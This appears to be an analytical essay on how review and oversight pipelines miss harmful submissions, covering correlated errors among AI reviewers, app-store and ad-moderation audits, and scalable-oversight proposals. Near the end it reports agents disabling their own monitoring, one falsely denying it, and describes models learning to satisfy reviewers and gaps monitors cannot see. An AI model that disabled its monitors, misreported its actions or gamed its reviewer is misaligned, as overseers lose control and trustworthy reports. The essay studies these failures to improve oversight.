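The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote by itself in the cloud. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both, "suggesting that oversight is not being meaningfully weakened". They acknowledge having no clean, direct way to measure this.

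Their conclusion is reasonable for the problems the reviewer notices. But if the writer and the reviewer share a blind spot, the reviewer won't comment on it, so the 46% would not change. The share of human-written pull requests that receive a comment would be a useful comparison, but OpenAI did not publish it.

Another OpenAI test is less reassuring. The researchers varied the reviewer's computing budget and measured how many known bugs it found. It consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in model-written code, and the share it found in model-written code fell faster as the budget shrank. Model-written bugs may just be harder to find, but shared blind spots could produce the same pattern. The test could also understate the problem, because its bugs came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so it left out any bug that reviewer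 had missed.

Trębacz and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that fewer pull requests now need bug fixes after merging. This is better evidence, because people who use the code can find bugs that the reviewer missed.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

If a model has the same blind spots when it reviews its own work, a company could have another company's model review it instead. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that this may help less than it seems to. The study compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while picking at random from the three wrong options would have matched only a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of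 the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A judge that relies on its own answer will approve a mistake it shares. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the results, because two models that both gave the correct answer would count as making the same error. Such cases would probably make up a larger share of the most accurate models' errors.

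Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure starts from this expected agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.5. The full version also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident the models are.

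Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. Nine judge models gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. In weak-to-strong training, the stronger model improved more on tasks where its mistakes differed from its supervisor's. These are correlations, and testing the cause directly is hard because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also changing its abilities.

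#### Larger panels

Several studies from 2026 ask whether a panel of models can overcome the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges:

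effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For nine judges, the effective number of independent judges is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise it above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel.

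People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the models' "errors" are arguably differences of opinion. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) avoids this by using maths problems and coding tasks with answers that a program can check. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of the maths problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is based on 17 problems, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On the coding tasks, all the models tested failed on the same 7.9%.

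Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole panel fails. If three reviewers each miss half of all harmful submissions, with no correlation between any two of them, the share that all three miss could be as high as a quarter or as low as zero. A company that relies on a panel therefore has to measure that share directly.

#### Why a different family may not help much

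Gorbett and colleagues tested the advice to choose a reviewer from another family of models. They gave true and false claims to 15 openly available models from five families, and used a simple classifier called a probe to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly.

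Under the joint-miss formula, correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors and the models' individual error rates accounted for the rest, so a modest fall in correlation made little difference. Individual pairs varied far more, jointly accepting between 0.5% and 29% of false claims. A company that picks its second reviewer by developer therefore ignores most of what determines how many errors the two reviewers share.

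The researchers also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They showed the models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share at least one error. The method can't detect a shared error when both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are consistent.

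### Second opinions on code and documents

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by Opus in a new session found 56 of them, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Together, these two reviews found 56.7% of the errors (85), while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. Both models missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent, so the correlation between their misses was about 0.3.

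Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance. So the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study also has practical weaknesses. Song did not manually check the program that matched comments to errors, and the main comparison uses the best of Opus's three runs.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.7 with Codex running GPT-5.5 and also finds that reviewer quality matters most. A review could fix a draft that failed its tests or break one that worked.

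| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts repaired | Drafts broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 | −10 |

An independent reviewer doesn't help if it replaces good work with bad. Claude's drafts got worse when a different model reviewed them, while Codex got most of the available benefit by reviewing its own drafts.

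Running the same reviewer again may achieve nothing. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes by AI agents. All the changes had passed their original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong. When Opus reviewed 20 of the changes again at the same setting, it reached the same verdict every time. Raising its effort from low to high was more useful, cutting the share of wrong changes it accepted from 67% to 45%.

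Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes at every setting. Two more wrong changes, which a software error had kept out of the main sample, passed all nine of their reviews. However, the classification may be too strict. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the change got wrong, so approving some of them may have been correct.

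Opus's memory may have been part of the problem. The changes were to Django, a widely used web framework, and Opus could often reproduce the official fix from the bug description alone. When Opus drew on this memory in a review, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% otherwise. Harder cases could explain the difference, but a reviewer that remembers the right fix may still not check the submitted one carefully.

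### Whether alignment methods fail together

AI companies often describe their safety measures as layers, so that one can catch what another lets through. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out how much this depends on the layers failing independently. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together in one in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in one in ten cases if their failures are perfectly correlated.

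Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that could defeat them:

- developers are unwilling to bear the cost of the method
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- a model starts pretending to be aligned early in training
- AI systems collude
- narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general
- judging a task is not much easier than doing it
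- a model's good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The cheapest methods shared the most vulnerabilities. Weak-to-strong training and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model makes the judgements people otherwise would, were vulnerable to the same six conditions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was vulnerable to all of these except collusion.

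Debate and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, shared only the last condition. Dung and Mai therefore think combining them is promising, if they are compatible.

They call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments. Two methods that are vulnerable to the same condition won't necessarily fail on the same occasion, so the overlap doesn't give a value for *r*. Some entries in their table are also debatable. One example is iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the result. They list it as safe from deception and collusion, but warn in the text that it may be prone to both.

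### What makes reviewers differ

#### Information

Reviewers with different training can still lack the same fact. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), four AI reviewers each had five chances to notice that a program broke a rule of medical coding, and none ever did. The rule says that the code for an injury's external cause can't be the main diagnosis. Another model that lacked the rule would presumably have missed the error too, but a reviewer given the rule in writing could have checked for it. However, someone has to know which rules to write down. In this study, the person who wrote the specifications had also planted the bugs, an advantage that real projects don't have.

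#### Tools

A reviewer that runs a program can catch mistakes it would miss when reading the code. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. Tools help less if the code's author controls what they measure, as when an agent writes tests that repeat its own misunderstanding.

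#### Training

Using a different model can help, as Song's mixed pair suggests, but the company name is a poor guide to which model to choose. A newer model from the same company may differ from the original in more useful ways than a competitor's model that is as old as the original. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 found the Claude Code bug that Opus 4.6 missed.

#### Task and incentives

A model can recognise mistakes in review that it makes when writing. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested whether models could find security problems in their own code, using 89 samples that a mathematical proof tool had shown to be vulnerable. The models identified 70 of them as vulnerable. Because every sample was vulnerable, the test can't show how often the models would raise a false alarm about safe code. But it suggests that many mistakes come from what a model is trying to do at the time rather than from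 a lack of knowledge.

The training reward matters for the same reason. OpenAI trains its code reviewer separately from the automated checks it uses to train its code writer. Those checks are allowed to be over-sensitive, but the reviewer has to keep developers' trust. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a writer may learn habits that satisfy the checks used in its training. If one of those checks also reviewed the finished code, the writer would already have been trained to pass it.

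#### Choosing an additional reviewer

None of these differences guarantees that a new reviewer will catch what the existing one misses. The most direct test is to try the new reviewer on harmful submissions that the existing one has approved.

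## Finding out what a pipeline missed

Developers find out immediately when a reviewer rejects a legitimate app, and they have a reason to complain, so the company hears about many of its false rejections. It may learn of a false approval only after somebody suffers harm, or never, because the submitter of a harmful app has every reason to keep quiet.

### What appeals reveal

Appeals give only a partial count even of false rejections. Developers contested at most about 16% of the app removals Apple made in 2025. Apple restored 423 apps, or 0.25% of all removals. That is a minimum for the share removed by mistake, because some developers with a good case won't appeal and Apple may wrongly turn down others. If uncontested removals were wrong as often as Apple reversed contested ones, it made about 2,700 mistaken removals in total.

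The success rate varied by country, from 0.7% in Türkiye to 2.2% in the United States and 3.3% in Canada. Developers in some countries may have had weaker cases, or Apple may have treated similar cases differently. The numbers are too small to conclude much, since Apple restored only 11 apps in Türkiye and 14 in Canada.

Apple does not publish a count of appeals against rejections, although it rejects about 12 submissions for every app it removes. Its count of submissions approved after a first rejection does not separate apps that developers fixed from any that Apple should have approved initially.

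The closest figure for false approvals is the 90,608 apps that Apple removed for fraud. Apple had approved these apps, though some may have become fraudulent later. The count includes only fraud that Apple has discovered, so it would rise if Apple approved more fraudulent apps or got better at finding them.

### Why counts of blocked apps don't measure safety

Google Play blocked 2.36 million policy-violating apps in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025, a fall of 26%. Google presents the 2025 figure as evidence that its protections are discouraging people from submitting malicious apps. That may be right, but leaving aside false rejections, the number of blocked apps is the number of violating apps submitted multiplied by the catch rate, so a lower catch rate would also reduce it. In this table, all numbers except those for blocked apps are hypothetical.

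| | Violating apps submitted | Catch rate | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.50 million | 94.4% | 2.36 million | 0.14 million |
| 2025, if people submitted fewer | 1.85 million | 94.4% | 1.75 million | 0.10 million |
| 2025, if detection got worse | 2.50 million | 70% | 1.75 million | 0.75 million |

The count of violating apps might fall for reasons other than deterrence. Google expanded its pre-review checks in 2025, and a developer who fixes a broken privacy policy link before submitting an app no longer adds to the count. That is an improvement, but it has nothing to do with malware. Google could also have changed its rules, or how it counts an app that it blocks several times.

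Some malicious developers may have moved off Google Play. Google's malware scanner identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside the store in 2025. One year's figure isn't enough to tell whether developers moved, but if they did, the store became safer while Android users still encountered some of the same apps elsewhere.

To separate these explanations, Google would need to publish the total number of submissions, the number of apps it blocked under each policy, and how many problems developers fixed after a pre-review warning. It would also need to estimate what it missed, either by testing its reviewers each year on malicious apps of similar difficulty or by closely examining a random sample of published apps. If deterrence explains the fall, malicious submissions should have become rarer while the catch rate on those tests held steady.

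### Planted test cases

A planted test case is a submission that someone knows to be harmful and plants to see whether the pipeline catches it. Anthropic did this when it inserted a dangerous command into its paid testers' coding sessions. Outsiders can also do this without the platform's help.

Global Witness, a campaign group, tested three platforms before the 2024 European Parliament elections. It sent each platform 16 adverts that were aimed at people in Ireland and contained election disinformation that the platforms' policies prohibit. TikTok approved all 16, YouTube approved two, and X approved none and suspended the account. Global Witness withdrew the adverts before anyone could see them.

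TikTok said a moderator had approved the adverts by mistake after an additional review, according to Global Witness' *TikTok performed worst in new test of social media platforms’ ability*. If one person made the same mistake 16 times, the test uncovered one fault, and 16 approvals out of 16 is a poor estimate of how often TikTok misses such adverts. The fault would still be serious, because the additional review was supposed to make the decision more reliable.

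*TikTok, Facebook approve ads with US election disinformation, study says* (2024) describes a test in October 2024 in which the group submitted eight adverts with false claims about the US election to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. TikTok approved four, despite its ban on political advertising. A TikTok spokesman quoted by Fortune (2024) said that the four had passed only the first stage of moderation and had not run. Withdrawing adverts before they run protects the public, but it also prevents the test from measuring any later checks.

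The same platform can have a good catch rate in one country and almost none in another. TikTok and YouTube both passed a test in the UK in 2024, but YouTube approved every advert in a test before India's election that year, according to Global Witness. In 2022, YouTube approved a full set of test adverts in Brazil. Global Witness' *Facebook and TikTok fail to block deceptive ads* reports that YouTube rejected all 20 adverts in a US test that same year, while TikTok approved 90%.

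TikTok missed 90% of the adverts in one US test and four of eight in another two years later. Fortune reports that the platforms had improved, especially Facebook, but these results don't establish that TikTok's miss rate fell from 90% to 50%. The tests used different adverts, and four misses out of eight are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

### How many test cases are enough

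Even a perfect score can hide a high miss rate if the test is small. Suppose a reviewer misses a share *m* of harmful submissions, and its verdicts on the planted cases are independent. The chance that it misses none of *n* cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate that would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *m* is small, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so

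*m* ≈ 3/*n*

A company therefore needs about 300 planted cases, with no misses, to show that its reviewer misses less than 1% of harmful submissions. If the reviewer misses one case, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the company needs about 470 cases in total. The table gives exact bounds.

| Planted cases | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 26% |
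| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

X's perfect score in the Irish test is thus compatible with missing about one such advert in six. Even that figure assumes that X judged all 16 adverts independently. If X identified one bad advert and suspended the account, which halted the rest, it made only one decision, and the upper bound on its miss rate is 95%.

The bound also applies only to submissions like the planted ones. If a tester submits 3,000 variations of the same false claim about voting by text message, a perfect score shows that the reviewer recognises that claim, but not whether it would catch a fake investment fund.

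#### Sampling what the reviewer approved

A random sample of approved submissions avoids this problem because it can include kinds of harm that no tester thought of. But harmful submissions are rare, so the sample may contain none. Suppose a reviewer blocks 80 harmful submissions and approves 9,821 submissions, 20 of which are harmful. A random sample of 300 approvals has a 54% chance of including none of those 20.

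If the sample contains no harmful submissions, the 3/*n* rule puts the harmful share of approvals below about 1%, or 98 submissions. The reviewer might then have caught only 80 of 178 harmful submissions, so the company could conclude only that its catch rate was above 45%, although the true rate in this example is 80%. A larger sample would narrow the range, but somebody has to examine each sampled approval more carefully than the original reviewer did, or they will miss the same harmful submissions.

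### Recounting Facebook's political adverts

Outsiders can do such an examination if the platform publishes what it approved. Facebook required advertisers to declare their political adverts and tried to detect undeclared ones. In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) went through 33.8 million adverts from about 215,000 advertisers and compared Facebook's decisions with their own.

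Worldwide, Facebook missed 161 undeclared political adverts for every 100 it flagged, so it caught at most 38% of them. The true figure was lower because many of the flags were wrong. In the United States, 55% of the adverts Facebook flagged were not political.

Facebook made so many mistakes of both kinds that it needed a better detector rather than a different threshold. It also missed political adverts much more often in some countries than in others. Among clearly political pages, the miss rate in some countries was up to 53 times the US rate.

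These results are old and don't show how Meta's current systems perform, but a planted test of 16 or 20 adverts could not have measured errors on this scale. The method worked because a researcher can usually tell from an advert and its page whether it is political. It would not work for finding phone chargers that catch fire, because nobody can identify those from a listing.

### Mystery shopping on Temu

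To find that out, somebody has to buy the charger and test it. The European Commission had an independent testing organisation do this in its investigation of the online marketplace Temu, which it fined €200 million in May 2026. The Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the test results without figures. A "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys posed medium or high risks, such as detachable parts that a child could choke on.

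The Commission fined Temu for failing to assess the risk properly, not simply for these products. In its 2024 assessment, Temu relied on general information about online retail rather than evidence about its own marketplace, such as product tests, and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods. Under EU law, the Commission can therefore fine a very large platform for not finding out what its pipeline missed. DW reported that Temu called the fine "disproportionate".

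#### A test with published counts

Euroconsumers' *Systemic failures in product compliance on TEMU and Shein* (2025) reports results from a separate exercise. Euroconsumers' Belgian member organisation bought 81 randomly chosen products from each marketplace, 27 in each of three categories, and sent them to accredited laboratories.

| Temu products | Tested | Failed | Failed with high severity |
|---|---|---|---|
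| Children's products | 27 | 26 | 8 |
| USB chargers | 27 | 26 | 5 |
| Jewellery | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Small samples are enough when failure is this common. With 26 failures out of 27, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from 81% to almost 100%. Across all three categories, 64% of the Temu products failed, and 73% of those from Shein, a competing marketplace.

Neither percentage describes the whole marketplace, because the organisation chose which categories to test. Many failures were also less alarming than the total suggests, since a missing label counted as a failure. About 16% of the Temu products had high-severity failures. Nobody outside the two companies knows how many unsafe products they blocked, so the test can't be used to work out what share either company's review caught.

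The organisation then reported some of the products to see how the companies would respond. When it wrote as an ordinary customer, both companies sent standard replies and took no action. When it wrote under its own name, Shein removed the products within days, while Temu took several weeks to respond. Neither removed similar products from other listings. A company that doesn't act on customers' reports loses one of the few ways it could find out about its false approvals.

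#### Where the case stands

The Commission has accepted Temu's plan for fixing the faults in its risk assessment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu promised in October to use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its changes reduce the risk, and it has four months to produce an interim assessment.

Meanwhile, the Commission has moved on from Temu's measurement of the problem to its response. On 17 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that Temu's product checks, content moderation and penalties for sellers are all inadequate (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Temu can still contest this, and a final decision could bring another fine.

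Part of the new case concerns evidence that Temu had or could easily have obtained. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports the Commission's view that Temu asks sellers for test reports on very few products and often doesn't check the ones it asks for. Temu also does spot checks but often hasn't followed up on the results. If the Commission is right, better measurement alone would not have made Temu's customers much safer.

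### Back-testing on known failures

A company that already knows about some of its false approvals can run a new reviewer on them and count how many it catches. Anthropic did this with the AI reviewer that now reads every proposed change to the company's code. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that, in a retrospective test, the reviewer could have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, before they reached users.

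All the bugs in the test had got past Anthropic's existing checks. They are the right bugs to measure against when deciding whether to add a reviewer, because the result estimates what AI review adds to those checks.

Anthropic does not say how many bugs it tested. If the reviewer caught 10 of 30, the 95% confidence interval would be 17% to 53%. With 100 of 300, it would be 28% to 39%. The result also doesn't measure false alarms, and an engineer who receives many of them may ignore a comment that points out a real bug. A bug that the reviewer "would have caught" would have been stopped only if somebody had read the comment and acted on it.

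Known failures also don't represent all failures. Engineers notice a bug that takes down a website and trace its cause, but one that slowly corrupts a few customers' records may never enter the test. If the reviewer is worse at finding quiet bugs, a third overestimates the share of all misses it would catch. Hindsight can also help the reviewer, for example if its model learned about an old bug in training. Anthropic could reduce that risk by testing a reviewer only on incidents that happened after its model's training ended.

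### When the platform can predict the test

A platform that knows how outsiders will measure it can improve its results without improving much else. In 2024, regulators in Japan were searching Meta's Ad Library, its public database of adverts, for scams. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify all advertisers. *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), Interaksyon's reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes what Meta did next. It is based on internal documents from the same collection as those about Meta's revenue from scams.

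Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find fraudulent adverts in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Meta's platforms. According to the documents, Meta wanted such adverts to be "not findable" when officials or reporters looked for them. After a few months, the staff's searches turned up fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A Japanese legislator publicly welcomed the fall in fraudulent adverts, and Japan did not require verification.

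Meta then used the method in other countries, with lists of keywords "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library. Searches now show only active adverts by default, which hides those Meta has already blocked, and Meta's systems recheck any advert that appears in a new search. Fraudulent adverts that somebody searches for therefore get a second check that others don't.

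Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said that removing scam adverts from the library is not misleading, because Meta removes them from its platforms too. He argued that fewer scam adverts in the library means fewer on the platform. He also denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

Stone is right that the deletions were real, and each one may have protected somebody, but they can make the improvement look far larger than it is. Suppose a platform has 10,000 scam adverts and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. If the platform deletes those 500, the regulators see scams fall by 100%, although the total has fallen by only 5%. The 3/*n* rule fails for the same reason. Finding no scams in four days of searches puts an upper limit on how much fraud there could be on the platform only if the searches are a fair sample of its adverts, and Meta had cleaned the part that regulators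 were sampling.

Regulators can make this harder by drawing adverts at random from the whole library instead of searching for familiar keywords. Meta could then improve its result only by removing scams everywhere. But if Meta's systems also rechecked each advert as the regulator opened it, the regulator would still see a cleaner set than users do. Collecting adverts from volunteers' screens would avoid that, since Meta would not know which users were taking part.

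## Which failures carry over to scalable oversight

A failure seen on platforms carries over to a proposal for AI oversight if the cause of the failure is also present in the proposal. For example, people who answer hundreds of permission prompts get tired and approve them by reflex, but fatigue hardly affects a model that does the same job.

The table applies this test to debate, AI critics, weak-to-strong training, chains of overseers (in which each approved model supervises a more capable one) and monitors that approve or block an agent's actions.

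| Cause present? | Debate | AI critics | Weak-to-strong training | Chains of overseers | Action monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | When somebody acts on the verdict | Yes | Mainly at release | Yes, at every step | Yes |
| Rubber-stamping | Yes, if the judge defers | Yes, in the person who reads the criticism | Little | Yes, if approval of one model lends trust to the next | Mainly in cases passed to people |
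| Exploitable checks | Yes, though the opponent can object | Yes, if training rewards passing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if training uses the verdicts |
| Stage gaps | Between the answer and its use | As in code review | Yes, after training | If an approved overseer later changes | If actions bypass the monitor |
| Correlated misses | Yes, if the debaters share a blind spot | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Unmeasured misses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

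These entries are inferences from how each proposal works, and only some have experimental support.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

A developer usually sets an action monitor's threshold, while customers or outsiders may suffer from its false approvals. Critics also have a threshold, which is how sure they must be before they comment, and somebody has to set it. In a chain where each model oversees the next, the developer has to decide whether each one is safe enough to do so, and every delay costs the developer money. If a developer supervised agents more strictly on its own servers than on its customers', that would be one sign of a misplaced threshold.

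A company could instead choose a maximum rate of harm and let the threshold adjust to meet it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, developed a method for this. An agent proposes several actions, one of which is always a safe default, such as doing nothing. Weaker models score every action, and an action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and the default's. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

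usefulness − *λ* × penalty

where *λ* controls how cautious the system is. After each action, the system learns whether it did harm (1) or not (0), and updates its caution:

new *λ* = *λ* + *η* × (harm − target rate)

The step size *η* controls how quickly *λ* changes. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, *λ* rises by 0.285 after a harmful action and falls by 0.015 after a harmless one. Nineteen harmless actions offset the rise from one harmful action, which keeps harm to about one action in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm can't exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default action is harmless and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it.

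The guarantee holds even if the overseers are bad at recognising harm, because the system can still meet the target by choosing the default so often that it gets little done.

#### Results on code and games

In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three candidate fixes for each of 300 real software issues. For the most thorough fix, there was a 50% chance of a secret instruction to add a security weakness. The other two were always safe, and the minimal fix was the default. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each fix after seeing it and four random files from the project.

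| Rule for choosing a fix | Fixes with an added weakness | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but the overseers' judgement contributed little. Suppose a company ignored the overseers and used the thorough fix for one randomly chosen issue in 11 and the minimal fix for the rest. On average, it would also release a weakness in 5% of cases, and it would solve 13.5% of the issues. Using the overseers solved only about two more issues out of 300 at the same 5% rate.

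The random rule works only if the company knows in advance how often the agent will add a weakness, but the calibrated method can adapt. When the researchers raised the chance of sabotage from 20% to 80% partway through another test, the actual rate stayed within about two percentage points of the target.

The method was more useful in a text adventure game that tracks ethical violations. With a target of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent earned about as much reward as without oversight.

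In either setting, the system has to detect which actions did harm. If it detects only a quarter of them, the true rate of harm could be 20% even if the system holds the detected rate to 5%. Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate and becomes more cautious only after harm has happened.

### Deference to a capable model

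People who judge an AI's answers often know that it is usually right. This gives them good reason to agree with it but doesn't help them find its mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of this problem. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question an AI model that was right about three of the four. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all the model's answers.

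Like an approval rate, overall accuracy doesn't show how well people caught the model's mistakes. Somebody who always agreed with the model would score 75% and catch none of its errors. Each participant faced one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) got that question right. The overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers, so they were only about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Even this overstates how well they caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model supported the right answer during the conversation.

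The researchers showed half of the participants the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made no clear difference to overall accuracy, but those participants did better when the model was wrong. The result somewhat supports debate, since a judge in a debate also hears the case against a wrong answer. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs to be repeated.

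More time and outside evidence did not solve the problem. In the second study, 106 freelancers each checked a model's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. After the research, they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The half who also received research questions written by the model scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. Ten people who did the research without seeing the model's answers also averaged 73%.

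In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, people with a model's help beat both unaided people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found signs that participants may have answered the factual questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy works less well as models learn more of what people know.

These models are old, and the participants were mostly not experts in the subjects, so the exact rates won't apply to an engineer reading a modern critic's comments. But reviewers defer because they expect the model to be right, and that expectation becomes stronger as models improve. Weak-to-strong training is less exposed to this problem because the supervisor can label examples before seeing the stronger model's answers. A developer can test whether a human judge adds anything by planting wrong answers and reporting how often the judge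 catches them and how often the judge rejects correct ones.

### Models that learn to satisfy their reviewer

A fraudster on a platform has to work out by trial and error what gets past the reviewer, but an AI model can learn this in training without intending to deceive anyone. If the reviewer's verdict is the reward, each update makes the model more likely to produce whatever the reviewer approves, including mistakes the reviewer can't see.

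In weak-to-strong training, the stronger model learns from the supervisor's labels, so it can pick up the supervisor's errors. Debate has a partial defence because each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims. This fails if the debaters cooperate to mislead the judge, or if some false claims are easier to argue for than the truth. A monitor is less exposed if the developer doesn't train on its verdicts, though an agent can still react to refusals during a task.

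A developer can detect the problem with a second, more expensive measure of quality that it never uses in training. If the reviewer's approval rate rises from 70% to 90% while the share of work that passes a close expert examination stays at 65%, the model has learned to satisfy the reviewer without doing better work. If the developer then trains on the experts' verdicts, the model could learn to satisfy the experts in the same way.

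### Actions outside the review

Of the five proposals, weak-to-strong training leaves the widest gap between what is checked and what happens later. The supervisor labels training examples, but the finished model acts in situations that nobody labelled. In debate, a judge might accept that a proposed change to a system is safe, and an agent might then make a slightly different change. In a chain of overseers, the developer might approve one overseer and then update it, so that an unapproved model judges the next model in the chain.

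A monitor with a high catch rate can still fail if an agent's actions never reach it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two such incidents at OpenAI in October. In both, an agent treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI also saw several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

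OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour, so the incidents don't establish that the agents wanted to escape supervision. Whatever the reason, an agent that can edit the system it works on may also be able to edit the part that monitors it, much as an agent that can edit its tests can weaken them.

Some designs deliberately rely on the agent's cooperation. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask for oversight. A person can overrule the agent only if it asks. In one simulation, the agent learned to ask near danger and finished its task without a safety violation. This approach could save a lot of human attention, but no app store would let developers decide when their apps are reviewed, and it doesn't protect anyone from an agent that prefers not to ask.

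A developer can look for gaps in the monitor's coverage by comparing its verdicts with a separate record of the actions that ran, kept where the agent can't change it. Any action without a matching verdict was not reviewed.

### Shared blind spots

If both sides of a debate are copies of the same model, neither is likely to point out a flaw that the model can't detect. The judge then hears two confident arguments that don't mention the flaw. A critic or monitor from the same model family as the agent may miss the same flaws as the agent. Weak-to-strong training works best when the weak and strong models make different mistakes, but if both make the same mistake, the labels won't correct it.

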